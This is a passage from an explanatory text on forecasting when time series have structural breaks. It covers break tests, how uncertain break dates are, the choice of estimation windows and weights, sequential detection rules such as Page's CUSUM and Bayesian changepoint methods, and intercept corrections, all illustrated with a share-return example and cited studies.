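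The test detects real clusters of volatility, but an analyst who treats each one as a new regime will assume that high volatility is permanent.

Corrected variance tests allow for fat tails, clustering or both. *Generalized Extreme Value Approximation to the CUMSUMQ Test for Constant Unconditional Variance* (Carrion-i-Silvestre and Sansó, 2023) calculates critical values that depend on the sample size and on how fat the tails are, and modifies Inclán and Tiao's algorithm accordingly.

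Tests for a change in the mean also give more false alarms when the noise has fat tails. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows that most of the extra false alarms fall near the start or end of the sample, where an extreme value has the most influence on an average. A minimum regime length reduces them, but it also excludes the most recent dates as possible breaks, and those matter most to a forecaster.

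### Why tests miss breaks

Extreme returns can also hide breaks, because they make the noise look larger than it usually is. *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) reports that ordinary tests for parameter changes in volatility models lost much of their power when simulated data contained outliers. Versions that give less weight to extreme returns kept their power, and did about as well as the ordinary tests when there were no outliers. Outliers can also shift the estimated date of a break in small samples, according to *Testing for Structural Breaks in Variance*.

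Some tests become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger. This can happen when a test estimates the noise from a model without a break, because a large shift then counts as noise. Correcting for persistent errors makes this worse, since a missed shift makes the errors look persistent and the correction then reduces the test statistic further. Casini and Perron find this problem in the CUSUM test, among others, and prefer sup-Wald tests, which model the break directly. Even those can lose power if the series has more breaks than the test allows for.

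Recent breaks are the hardest to detect. With 200 daily returns and the usual trimming, the search cannot place a break in the last 30 days. Hansen describes a separate test that Andrews proposed in 2003 for breaks near the end of the sample. It combines the last few errors into one statistic, calculates the same statistic for every earlier stretch of equal length, and counts how many are at least as large. If fewer than 5% are, the analyst concludes that the model has recently changed.

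This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it can't make up for a shortage of data. If the share's new regime has lasted 20 days, the fall in the average return lowers the sum of the last 20 errors by about 5 points. Without a break, that sum has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a 5% test would detect the change only about a quarter of the time. Hansen applied two versions of Andrews's test to the last three years of the US output data at each of eight forecast horizons. Only one of the sixteen results was significant at the 5% level, and Hansen concluded that there was no evidence of recent instability.

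A break can harm a forecast even when it is too small to detect, as in the 30-day return example. Other breaks are statistically significant but too small for splitting the sample to improve the forecast. Tom Boot and Andreas Pick designed a test for whether splitting would help.

### How uncertain the date is

Least squares estimates the break date as the one that gives the smallest total squared error. For a change in the mean, Bai's approximate 95% confidence interval extends 11σ²/δ² periods on either side of the estimated date, where δ is the size of the change and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

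If a series with noise of 1 shifts by 2, the interval extends about three periods on either side. In the share example the shift is only 0.3, so the interval extends 122 days on either side. If the estimate were day 150, the interval would run from day 28 to beyond the end of the sample. More data does not narrow the interval, because only observations near the break help to locate it.

The formula also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when breaks are small. In Altansukh and Osborn's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true date 93% of the time after a large change in the intercept, 65% after a small one, and only 50% when volatility quadrupled at the same time as a large change. A newer method by Yunjong Eo and James Morley contained the true date 98% of the time after a large change, 91% after a small one, and 100% when volatility also quadrupled, but in that last case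 its set of possible dates covered 42 of the 100 periods on average.

Hansen's estimates for US output show how far methods can disagree. The best estimate of the date of a break in the coefficients is the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval runs from 1979 to 1982, while a more cautious method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate. For the fall in variance, Bai's interval covers a few months in 1983, and Elliott and Müller's runs from 1980 to 1993.

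If the parameters drift gradually, no single date marks the break. Suppose the average daily return falls in a straight line from +0.2% on day 1 to −0.1% on day 200. The averages of the two parts differ by 0.15 points wherever the analyst splits the sample. Chow's statistic is largest at the midpoint because two equal parts give the most precise comparison. With enough data or little enough noise, the analyst would find a significant break on day 100, although the rate of decline did not change that day. The average return after day 100 is −0.025%, so a forecast based on the second half alone would still be 0.075 points a day above the −0.1% average reached on day 200.

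## Choosing how much old data to use

Discarding data from before a break removes the bias but makes the new estimates less precise. The best estimation window depends on the size of the shift, the amount of noise and how long the new regime has lasted.

### When post-break data alone forecast better

Suppose the mean shifts by δ after n₁ observations, another n₂ observations follow, and the noise has standard deviation σ throughout. The noise in the outcome is the same whichever data the forecaster uses, so the choice of data depends only on bias and estimation error.

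The average of the post-break data has no bias and an estimation error of σ²/n₂. The average of the whole sample has a smaller estimation error, σ²/(n₁ + n₂), but a bias of δn₁/(n₁ + n₂). The post-break average therefore forecasts better if

σ²/n₂ < σ²/(n₁ + n₂) + δ²n₁²/(n₁ + n₂)²

which simplifies to

δ > σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Splitting the sample improves forecasts if the true shift between the two regimes' averages is larger than the standard error of their estimated difference.

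In the share example, the average daily return falls by 0.3 points after day 150, volatility is 1%, and the forecaster is at day 200. The threshold is √(1/150 + 1/50), or about 0.16 points, so splitting is better. Over the next 30 days, the MSFE is made up as follows:

| Data used | Squared bias | Estimation error | Noise | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 days | 45.6 | 4.5 | 30 | 80.1 |
| Last 50 days | 0 | 18 | 30 | 48.0 |

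Splitting cuts the MSFE by 40%, but by only about 3% for a forecast of the next day alone. The threshold is 0.16 points at both horizons because the bias and the error in the estimated mean both grow in proportion to the number of days ahead.

The threshold is higher soon after a break. After ten days it is 0.33 points, and the pooled average forecasts better despite mixing two regimes. The two methods are equally accurate on the twelfth day. The economist Jari Hännikäinen similarly found that an expanding window often gave the most accurate forecasts of US output and inflation soon after a break. Data revisions make the newest economic figures less reliable, and noise has much the same effect on daily returns.

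### Keeping a few observations from the old regime

The forecaster can also use the new data plus part of the old. If old observations make up a share a of the window, the squared bias is a²δ² and the estimation error is σ²(1 − a)/n₂. The first few old observations add almost no squared bias, because a² is tiny when a is small, but they reduce the estimation error in proportion to a. The sum is smallest when

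a = σ² / (2n₂δ²)

For the share, a is 1/9, so the best window contains the 50 new days and about six old ones. This lowers the 30-day MSFE only from 48 to 47. If the average return had fallen by 0.15 points instead of 0.3, the best window would have included 40 old days. Its MSFE would have been 44.0, compared with 45.9 for the full sample and 48.0 for the post-break data alone.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) derives this rule for regression models and extends it to breaks in volatility. Old data are more useful if they come from a calmer period. If the share's volatility had doubled to 2% at the break, the extended rule would include about 44 old days instead of six. If it had halved, the rule would include none.

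With several breaks, the value of old data also depends on the direction of the changes. If the mean has moved the same way each time, the oldest observations are the most misleading. If it has moved away and come back, the oldest observations may be closer to the current mean than the data in between.

The formula depends on the size of the shift, which the forecaster has to estimate. In the share example, the estimate has a standard error of 0.16 points. If the estimate is one standard error too small, the formula gives about 58 old days to keep, and if it is one standard error too large, the formula gives two.

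### What happens when the date is unknown

Because of such errors, Pesaran and Timmermann also propose methods that need neither the size of the break nor its date. One is cross-validation, which chooses the window by its recent forecasting record:

1. Set aside the last quarter of the sample.
2. Pick a start date, fit the model to the data from that date onwards, and forecast each set-aside observation using only the data before it.
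3. Repeat for every start date that leaves at least a tenth of the sample for the first fit.
4. Use the start date with the lowest MSFE.

Another is to make a forecast from every possible start date and take the plain average.

They compared the methods on 5,000 simulated samples, in which a series depended on its own previous value and on one predictor. The table gives each method's mean squared forecast error (MSFE) divided by that of a model fitted to all the data, for samples of 100 observations with a change after observation 75. A value below 1 means the method had a lower error than the model fitted to all the data.

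| Method | No break | Predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | Coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | Only volatility changes (quadruples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data, true date | n/a | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| Cross-validated window | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Average over all windows | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

If the break is large, estimating its date and discarding the earlier data works almost as well as knowing the date. If the break is smaller, averaging forecasts from models fitted to different windows of data works better. When only the volatility changes, all these methods forecast less accurately than a model fitted to the full sample, and splitting the data at an estimated date is the least accurate.

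The date estimates were poor even for the large break. The Bai–Perron procedure placed it at observation 62 on average, 13 observations too early, so the forecaster used nearly 40 observations when only 25 came from the new regime. This increased forecast error fairly little, because a forecaster with so few new observations can benefit from including some old ones. Also estimating the size of the break, to apply the formula for the best window, generally gave slightly worse forecasts than using only the data after the estimated date.

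Cross-validation did badly with the large break because the quarter set aside to compare the windows coincided with the new regime. Every candidate window had to start at observation 65 or earlier, so each included at least ten observations from the old regime. Cross-validation cannot select a window made up only of the most recent data, because it needs those data to compare the windows.

### A test for whether splitting will help

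Standard tests also detect shifts that are too small to justify splitting the sample. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, therefore test the null hypothesis that the shift is exactly the size at which the full sample and the post-break data forecast equally well, rather than the usual null of no shift.

If the forecaster knows the break date, that size is one standard error, as in the rule above. The test statistic is the square of the estimated shift, measured in standard errors. Under the usual null hypothesis, the estimated shift is centred on zero and lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time, so the critical value is 1.96², or 3.84. Under Boot and Pick's null hypothesis, it is centred on one standard error and exceeds about 2.65 standard errors 5% of the time, so the critical value is 7.00, the square of that number.

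If the forecaster has to estimate the date, the shift must be larger before splitting helps, because an error in the date also makes the post-break forecast worse. Boot and Pick calculated the size by simulation for large samples, with a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of dates:

| Share of the sample before the break | Shift at which the forecasts are equally good (standard errors) | 5% critical value |
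|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.99 | 23.7 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 13.3 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 11.4 |

Early breaks need the largest shifts to be detected. A search that excludes the first 15% of the sample tends to date an early break too late, which discards useful data. It tends to date a late break too early, which adds a few old observations to a short window and does little harm.

For the share, 75% of the sample comes from before the break, so the average return has to fall by about 1.43 × 0.16 = 0.23 points before splitting at an estimated date helps. The true fall of 0.3 points is larger than that, but for the test statistic to exceed 13.3, the estimated fall would have to be about 0.6 points, twice the true one. At the true break date, the statistic exceeds 13.3 in only about 4% of samples. Even a forecaster who knew the date and used the critical value of 7.00 would split only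 21% of the time when following the test. The test helps forecasters avoid splitting when they shouldn't, but it also makes them miss many chances to improve their forecasts.

In the monthly US data that Boot and Pick examined, many of the detected breaks were too small to justify discarding the older observations. They forecast 130 economic and financial series from July 1970 to October 2015, using autoregressions fitted to the previous ten years. With one lag, the standard test found a break in 21.9% of the estimation samples, but their test found one that mattered for forecasting in only 10.2%. With six lags, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%.

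Boot and Pick split the sample only when a test indicated that they should. In samples where at least one test found a break, forecasts based on their test had a lower mean squared forecast error than those based on the standard test, by 5.2% with one lag and 7.1% with six. The gains were largest for interest rates and exchange rates, at 12% and 15%. With one lag, they found hardly any relevant breaks in the stock-market series.

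The timing of the breaks also mattered. After the 2008–09 crisis, the two tests found similar numbers of breaks. From 2010, the standard test kept finding many, while Boot and Pick's test found far fewer. By then the crisis fell earlier in each ten-year window, where a break has to be larger to justify splitting the data.

### Rolling windows

Many forecasters use a rolling window, such as the last 250 trading days, instead of looking for a break. They rely on the window to drop data from old regimes in time. The table shows how the window's length affects the 30-day MSFE in the share example on day 200, and what the MSFE would have been if the average return had never changed.

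| Window | Return falls after day 150 | No break |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 50 days | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 100 days | 59.3 | 39.0 |
| 200 days | 80.1 | 34.5 |

A 50-day window is close to ideal here only because the break is 50 days old. A month later, the same window would be needlessly short. With no break, it is best to use all the data.

Forecasters choose the length of the data window largely by habit. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026) note in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* that researchers choosing portfolios have used windows of five or ten years, while those forecasting risk often use 250 or 500 days. Bank regulations set a minimum of 250 observations for some risk measures but do not specify the best length.

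Rolling windows have a clearer justification when the parameters drift. In the earlier example of a steady fall over 200 days, the average daily return changes by s = 0.0015 points a day, and the average of the last R days lags behind the current value by about sR/2. The squared bias is s²R²/4, the estimation error is σ²/R, and their sum is smallest when

R³ = 2σ²/s²

This gives a window of about 96 days. If the drift were half as fast, the best window would be about 59% longer.

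The speed of the drift is as hard to measure as the size of a break. A straight line fitted to these 200 returns estimates the daily change with a standard error of 0.0012 points, almost as large as the change itself.

In 2017, Atsushi Inoue, Lu Jin and Barbara Rossi proposed a way to choose the window length R from the data. The forecaster first fits a model to a long "pilot" window, letting each coefficient change linearly over time, and uses it to estimate the current coefficients. The forecaster then fits the ordinary model, with constant coefficients, to a range of shorter windows and chooses the window whose forecast is closest to the pilot model's.

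The chosen forecast can't be much better than the pilot forecast it has to match. In the share example, the end of the fitted line estimates the current average return with a standard error of 0.14 points, the same as a 50-day average. The method should therefore work better for series with less noise than daily returns. Boot and Pick found that the method gave better forecasts when they used their own test, instead of the standard one, to decide whether to shorten the window at all.

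*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the method to factor-augmented regressions, which summarize many variables, such as hundreds of economic indicators, in a few common factors and use those factors as predictors. The forecaster has to estimate both the factors and the coefficients, so a short window adds error in two places. Each variable's link to the factors may also change over time, so Djogbenou lets these links change linearly over the pilot window too. The procedure substantially reduced the MSFE in simulations. The theory assumes that coefficients change smoothly and that the number of factors stays fixed, but a large sudden break can change how many factors the usual methods find.

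### Weighting old data instead of dropping it

A rolling window gives each observation full weight until it leaves the window, whereas exponential weights reduce its influence gradually. Each observation counts γ times as much as the one after it, where γ is slightly below one. At γ = 0.95, an observation from 50 days ago counts 8% as much as today's. The weighted average is then about as precise as a plain average of 39 days, and collecting more data doesn't make it more precise.

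*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) shows that exponential weights are the best choice for a mean that takes a small random step every period. The right γ is the one for which (1 − γ)/√γ equals the typical size of the steps relative to the noise. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to steps about 5% as large as the noise. For a share with 1% daily volatility, the average daily return would move by about 0.05 percentage points a day, and typically by 0.8 points over 250 trading days. No ordinary share's average return changes that fast. At γ = 0.98, the typical change over 250 days is still about 0.3 points, as large as the break in the share example.

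For a single sudden break, Pesaran and colleagues find that the best weights take only two values, one for each regime. In the share example, each post-break day should count 14.5 times as much as a pre-break day. The 150 pre-break days together then get 17% of the weight, and the 30-day MSFE is 44.9, lower than with any single window.

When a series has had two breaks, the oldest data can be the data that should get the most weight. Suppose the three regimes have 30, 30 and 40 observations, and that the mean was half a noise standard deviation below its current level in the first regime and 1.5 standard deviations above it in the second. Each observation from the first regime should then get about 20% more weight than one from the current regime, because the low early values offset the high ones in the middle.

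These weights depend on the dates and sizes of the breaks. When forecasters know neither, Pesaran and colleagues average the best weights over all possible dates of a single break. In a large sample, the resulting "robust" weight on observation t out of T is approximately proportional to −ln(1 − t/T). The weights rise slowly at first and steeply towards the end. With 200 observations, the last counts nearly eight times as much as one in the middle.

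Averaging forecasts from estimation windows of different lengths also gives less weight to older data, because recent observations fall inside every window and old ones only inside the longest. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, prove that for a series whose mean has shifted once, the averaged forecast has a smaller bias than the forecast from the longest window alone.

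The table compares these methods for the share on day 200, again using the 30-day MSFE.

| Method | Return falls after day 150 | No break |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all 200 days | 80.1 | 34.5 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.98 | 49.5 | 39.4 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.99 | 59.9 | 35.9 |
| Average over windows of 20 to 200 days | 53.7 | 37.4 |
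| Robust weights | 52.1 | 38.9 |
| Best weights, date and size known | 44.9 | 34.5 |

Averaging forecasts from models fitted to different windows removes most of the extra forecast error caused by the break, but raises the error by about 8% if there was no break. The forecaster only has to choose a minimum window length, without dating the break or testing for one. Exponential weights can do slightly better, but the result depends on the weighting parameter γ, which the forecaster has to choose in advance.

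In simulations by Pesaran and colleagues, weights based on an estimated break worked well when the break was large but not when it was small. The samples had 100 observations, with a break after observation 90. A shift of half a noise standard deviation was too small to date well, and weights based on the estimated break gave a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) 1.4% higher than equal weights did. Compared with equal weights, robust weights lowered the MSFE by 7% and averaging over windows lowered it by 6%, while the true best weights would have lowered it by 12.5%. When the shift was two standard deviations, weights based on the estimated break lowered the MSFE by 74%, compared with 34% for robust weights and 29% for averaging.

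Shifts in average returns are nearly always at the small end of this range. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures contracts for 20 share indices, in samples that end in November 2008, during the financial crisis. The table shows each method's average RMSFE relative to that of a forecast that uses only the data after the last detected break.

| Method | Relative RMSFE |
|---|---|
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.000 |
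| Last 15 weeks | 0.987 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 | 0.972 |
| Last 156 weeks | 0.971 |
| Expanding window | 0.970 |
| Average over ten windows within the last 156 weeks | 0.968 |

Searching for breaks and fitting only to the data after them gave the worst forecasts. Averaging was significantly more accurate than this method in 40% of the series. It was not significantly more accurate than the expanding window in any series, and its average RMSFE was only about 0.2% lower than the expanding window's. The post-break forecasts had less bias than either alternative, so the search did detect some real changes, but the short windows made the forecasts less precise, which increased the error by more than the lower bias reduced it.

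### Windows for risk forecasts

Shifts in volatility are much larger relative to the noise than shifts in average returns, so a short window helps more when forecasting risk. Suppose daily volatility doubled from 1% to 2% fifty days ago, and a bank sets its 1% Value-at-Risk from the losses of the last 250 days. The estimated limit is about 3.3% instead of the correct 4.65%, and losses exceed it on nearly 5% of days. A 50-day window would contain only the new regime, but it would include on average only 0.5 losses beyond the true 1% limit, far too few to estimate the limit directly.

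Li and colleagues choose a new window every day by looking for the longest one that is still consistent with recent data:

1. List candidate windows, from a short minimum up to the whole sample.
2. Estimate the VaR from each window.
3. Take a candidate and compare it with every shorter window. Measure how much worse its estimate fits the days in the shorter window than the estimate made from those days alone.
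4. Reject the candidate if the gap is larger than chance would explain in any comparison. To find out how large a gap chance can produce, resample the days in the shorter window many times, re-estimate each time, and take the 90th percentile of the resulting gaps.
5. Use the longest candidate that survives.

If neighbouring days are related, as in volatile markets, they resample blocks of days so that clusters stay together.

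The same procedure can choose a window for the mean. In the share example, if the sample averages equal the true ones, the 200-day and 50-day averages differ by 0.225 points, and chance could explain a gap of up to 0.233. The 200-day window also passes every other comparison, so the forecaster would keep all 200 days and the full bias. The method works only when breaks are large relative to the noise.

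The breaks in Li and colleagues' simulations were easy to see. Each series had 2,000 observations, and the task was to forecast the value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level. The table gives the average squared difference between the forecast and the true VaR over 1,000 simulations. The first two columns cover series whose mean shifts by between two and four times the standard deviation of the noise.

| Window | One shift in the mean | Two shifts in the mean | Two shifts in both mean and volatility |
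|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, resampled threshold | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Adaptive, threshold from a fixed formula | 0.072 | 0.373 | 0.058 |
| Last 250 observations | 0.028 | 0.156 | 0.059 |
| Last 500 observations | 0.050 | 0.303 | 0.102 |
| Last 750 observations | 0.071 | 0.393 | 0.143 |
| All observations | 0.125 | 0.503 | 0.287 |

The adaptive window with a resampled threshold had the lowest error in all three cases. The version Huang and Wang proposed in 2025, which uses a formula for the threshold, did worse than a plain 250-day window in two of them. The user has to set constants in the formula, and the values Li and colleagues used made the method slow to reject windows that were too long.

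The adaptive method's lead over the 250-day window was smallest in the last column, where volatility also changes and the noise doubles after the first break. Real markets are closer to this case, although the simulated mean still moves by at least one standard deviation. Li and colleagues report that, on market data, both adaptive methods reacted faster than fixed windows to the 2008 crisis and the Covid-19 crash, and had lower total forecast losses.

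## Recognising a new break and correcting the forecast

In the weeks after a break, forecasters have too few new observations to refit their model. In the share example, the post-break average is less accurate than the pooled average until the twelfth day, and the forecaster does not know that a break has happened. Forecasters can watch for breaks as data arrive. They can also adjust the old model's forecasts by its recent errors, without deciding whether a break has happened.

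### Page's running total

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule in 1954 for checking data one observation at a time. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, sets out the modern version. For the share whose average daily return falls from +0.2% to −0.1%, with a volatility of 1%, it works as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Give each day's return a score of 0.3 × (0.05 − return), with the return in percent.
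3. Add the score to the total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Each return's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely that return is in the new regime than in the old one. A loss of 1% scores +0.315 and a gain of 1% scores −0.285. The average score is −0.045 before the break, so the running total keeps returning to zero, and +0.045 afterwards, so the total climbs.

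The last day on which the total stood at zero also gives a rough estimate of the break date. Without the reset, the total could drift far in the wrong direction before the break, and the new regime would first have to undo that drift. Fremdt (2013), in *Asymptotic Distribution of the Delay Time in Page's Sequential Procedure*, shows that Page's version detects a break faster than ordinary sums when the break comes late in the monitoring period.

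### The price of a fast alarm

A low threshold finds breaks quickly but raises many false alarms. Lorden worked out the exchange rate between the two in 1971. If the threshold is a, false alarms are on average at least eᵃ days apart. To keep them 1,000 days apart, the forecaster can set the threshold at ln(1,000), or 6.9. After the break the total climbs by the average score per day, which statisticians call the information per observation. This gives

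delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

When the mean shifts by δ noise standard deviations, the information is δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. When volatility rises by a factor of q, the information is (q² − 1)/2 − ln q, which is 0.81 if volatility doubles. The table gives the delay in observations.

| Change | Information per observation | One false alarm per 250 | One per 1,000 | One per 10,000 |
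|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.3 standard deviations | 0.045 | 123 | 154 | 205 |
| Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 11 | 14 | 18 |
| Mean shifts by 2 standard deviations | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Volatility doubles | 0.81 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

A forecaster who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days would need about 150 days to notice the fall in the share's average return, but only about nine to notice a doubling of volatility.

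The approximation is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and it overstates the delay, especially for faint shifts. In the share example, a threshold of 6.9 would produce a false alarm about once every 31,000 days, and a threshold of about 3.6 is enough for one every 1,000 days. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives more precise formulas, which reduce the estimated delay to about 65 days for the share and about seven and a half days for a doubling of volatility. Over those 65 days the old model forecasts a gain of 13%, but the average outcome is a loss of 6.5%.

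Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay than Page's rule. Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's rule has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its false-alarm rate.

These results assume that the forecaster knows both regimes and lacks only the date of the break. If the share's average return fell by 0.15 points instead of 0.3, the score would average zero after the break, so the total would not tend to rise. Lorden calculated the total for every plausible size of shift and used the largest one. In the limit of rare false alarms, this detects the break as quickly as if the size were known.

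Extreme returns can trigger false alarms. A rule designed to detect a doubling of volatility from 1%, with a threshold of 6.9, raises an alarm after a single 4.5% move. If returns were normally distributed, a move that large would happen about once in 150,000 days. Under a fat-tailed Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, it happens about once in 470 days, so false alarms are much more frequent than planned. Replacing each return with its rank among the returns so far limits the influence of any one day.

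Pepelyshev and Polunchenko tried Page's rule on the share price of Host Hotels & Resorts, an American hotel owner, from 2000 to 2007. A search of the whole sample had dated a break to mid-March 2003, when the price began to recover from the September 2001 attacks and a weak economy. The rule raised an alarm about one day after that date.

The quick alarm is weak evidence that the test detects breaks fast, because its threshold was set to give a false alarm about once every seven trading days. At that rate, an alarm soon follows any date. The test also used averages and volatilities for the two regimes taken from the full sample, which nobody had in March 2003. The average daily price change rose by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and Page's rule, set to give one false alarm per 1,000 days, would need roughly 240 days to detect a shift of that size.

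### Testing again with every new observation

Forecasters who repeat an ordinary break test each time new data arrive become increasingly likely to get a false alarm. If they test after every observation whether the average forecast error so far differs from zero, at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37% after 100 observations and 53% after 1,000, even if nothing has changed. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that this chance eventually reaches 100%.

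They proposed tests that control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. One of them adds up the standardized one-step forecast errors, as the CUSUM test does. The forecaster needs an initial stretch of m observations without a break, and raises an alarm if the total after n observations crosses a boundary. A suitable boundary for a 5% chance of a false alarm is

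±√(n × (7.8 + ln(n/m)))

A forecaster who uses Page's rule accepts a false alarm now and then. With this method, 95% of forecasters would never see one, but the boundary keeps widening, so later breaks take longer to detect. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the delay depended on when the break happened as well as on its size relative to the noise.

Re-estimating the model during monitoring makes the test even slower. Suppose monitoring of the share starts on day 150, just as its average return falls. By day 1,000 the total averages −85, but the boundary is at −98. On average the total never reaches the boundary, because the estimated mean gradually adjusts to the post-break returns and the errors shrink. The test would raise an alarm only in samples where noise happened to push the total past the boundary.

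### A probability for every possible break date

An alarm is a yes-or-no signal. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for each possible time since the last break, which they call the run length. Each day the method does the following:

1. For every run length, calculate how likely today's return was, using only the returns since that possible break.
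2. Multiply the probability of each run length by this likelihood.
3. Move most of each result to a run length one day longer, and a small share to zero, in case a new regime starts tomorrow. For daily returns, Adams and MacKay used a share of 1/250, which assumes a break about once a year.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
5. Forecast tomorrow's return separately for each run length, and average the forecasts using the probabilities as weights.

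Suppose the current regime has a volatility of 1%, a new regime would have a volatility of 3%, and the probability that a new one starts today is 0.4%. A return of −4% is about 400 times as likely in the new regime, so it raises the probability that the regime has changed to 62%. A return of 0.5% the next day would lower that probability to 38% and make the −4% look more like an outlier, while a 3% loss would raise it to 97%.

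The forecaster does not have to declare a break or choose an estimation window. This method shifts weight to short windows when recent data fit the old regime badly, whereas the averaging in the previous section gives windows of every length the same weight regardless of the data.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from July 1972 to June 1975, a period that included the Watergate affair and the Arab oil embargo. They assumed an average return of zero and constant volatility within each regime, so the model can treat each volatility cluster as a new regime. Their chart shows the estimated volatility and run lengths alongside three political events, but they did not compare the forecasts with those of another method.

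The method also has as little information to work with as Page's rule, because evidence for the fall in the share's average return still accumulates at only 0.045 a day. Even if a forecaster knew both averages, it would take about 123 days for a break on one particular day to become as likely as no break. The total probability of a recent break would rise sooner, because it adds up the probabilities of many possible dates.

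### Acting on an alarm

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tested whether monitoring for breaks improves forecasts. Their forecaster uses a model fitted to the full sample and a cumulative-sum test of the kind Chu and colleagues introduced. When the test signals a break, the forecaster treats that date as the break date, waits five periods for new data, and then gradually shifts weight from the full-sample model to one fitted only to data since the signal.

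They compared this with rolling windows, exponential weights and averaging over all windows, none of which need an alarm. In their simulations, monitoring began after observation 100, the intercept of an AR(1) changed at observation 110, and the forecasts ended at observation 150. The table gives the RMSFE relative to a model fitted to the full sample, for a series with a slope of zero and an intercept that starts at zero.

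| Method | No change | Intercept rises to 0.4 | Rises to 0.8 | Rises to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 20-period transition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Last 20 observations | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Last 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Monitoring never did worse than the full sample, but its delays meant it missed most of the available gain. In a constant-mean model with the boundary above, a shift of 1.6 noise standard deviations would take more than 20 observations to raise an alarm, because the model keeps adapting. After the five-period wait, fewer than 15 forecasts would remain, and most of their weight would still be on the full-sample model. The forecaster also discards the observations between the break and the alarm, though they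 come from the new regime.

Eklund and colleagues then forecast 94 British and 97 American quarterly economic series one quarter ahead. The table gives the average RMSFE relative to a full-sample AR(1).

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 40-quarter transition | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Last 40 quarters | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
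| Average over all windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The gains are larger in Britain than in the United States. A Bai–Perron search found breaks in 33 of the 94 British series and 6 of the 97 American ones. In the American data for 1975–86, averaging over windows was significantly worse than using the full sample in 12 series and significantly better in none.

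Monitoring was less risky than averaging over windows. At worst, its RMSFE for a British series was 5% above the full-sample model's, compared with 30% for averaging. Eklund and colleagues still conclude that the gains from monitoring are too small to recommend it.

### Adding the latest error to the forecast

Eklund and colleagues left out the methods Hendry has long recommended, which correct the forecast directly, without first detecting a break or refitting the model. The simplest is the intercept correction. If the model's forecast was 2 too low last quarter, the forecaster raises this quarter's forecast by 2. Economists who ran large models made these corrections for decades, calling them "add factors".

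In a constant-mean model, the forecast plus the latest error is simply the latest observation. Adding the average of the last k errors gives the average of the last k observations, which is a rolling window of length k. If all k come from the new regime, the correction removes the bias b but adds an estimation error of σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It improves the forecast only if

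b² > σ²/k

Correcting by the latest error alone (k = 1) helps only if the bias is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. In the share example, the pooled forecast on day 200 is 0.225 points too high and volatility is 1%, so the correction helps only if it averages at least 20 errors. Over 30 days, correcting by the latest error alone gives an MSFE of 930, compared with 80 for the pooled forecast. After a day with a 2% loss, for example, the corrected forecast for the next 30 days would be a loss of 60%.

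The same trade-off applies to an AR(1). The table gives the one-step mean squared forecast error, with a noise variance of 1, when the intercept has shifted and the forecaster keeps the old parameters. The values apply when every forecast error used in the correction comes from after the break.

| Shift in the intercept | No correction | Latest error added | Average of last four errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
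| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) describes the correction as a form of insurance. It increases the forecast error variance whether or not there is a break. Averaging several errors increases the variance less but takes longer to work, because at first some of the errors come from before the break.

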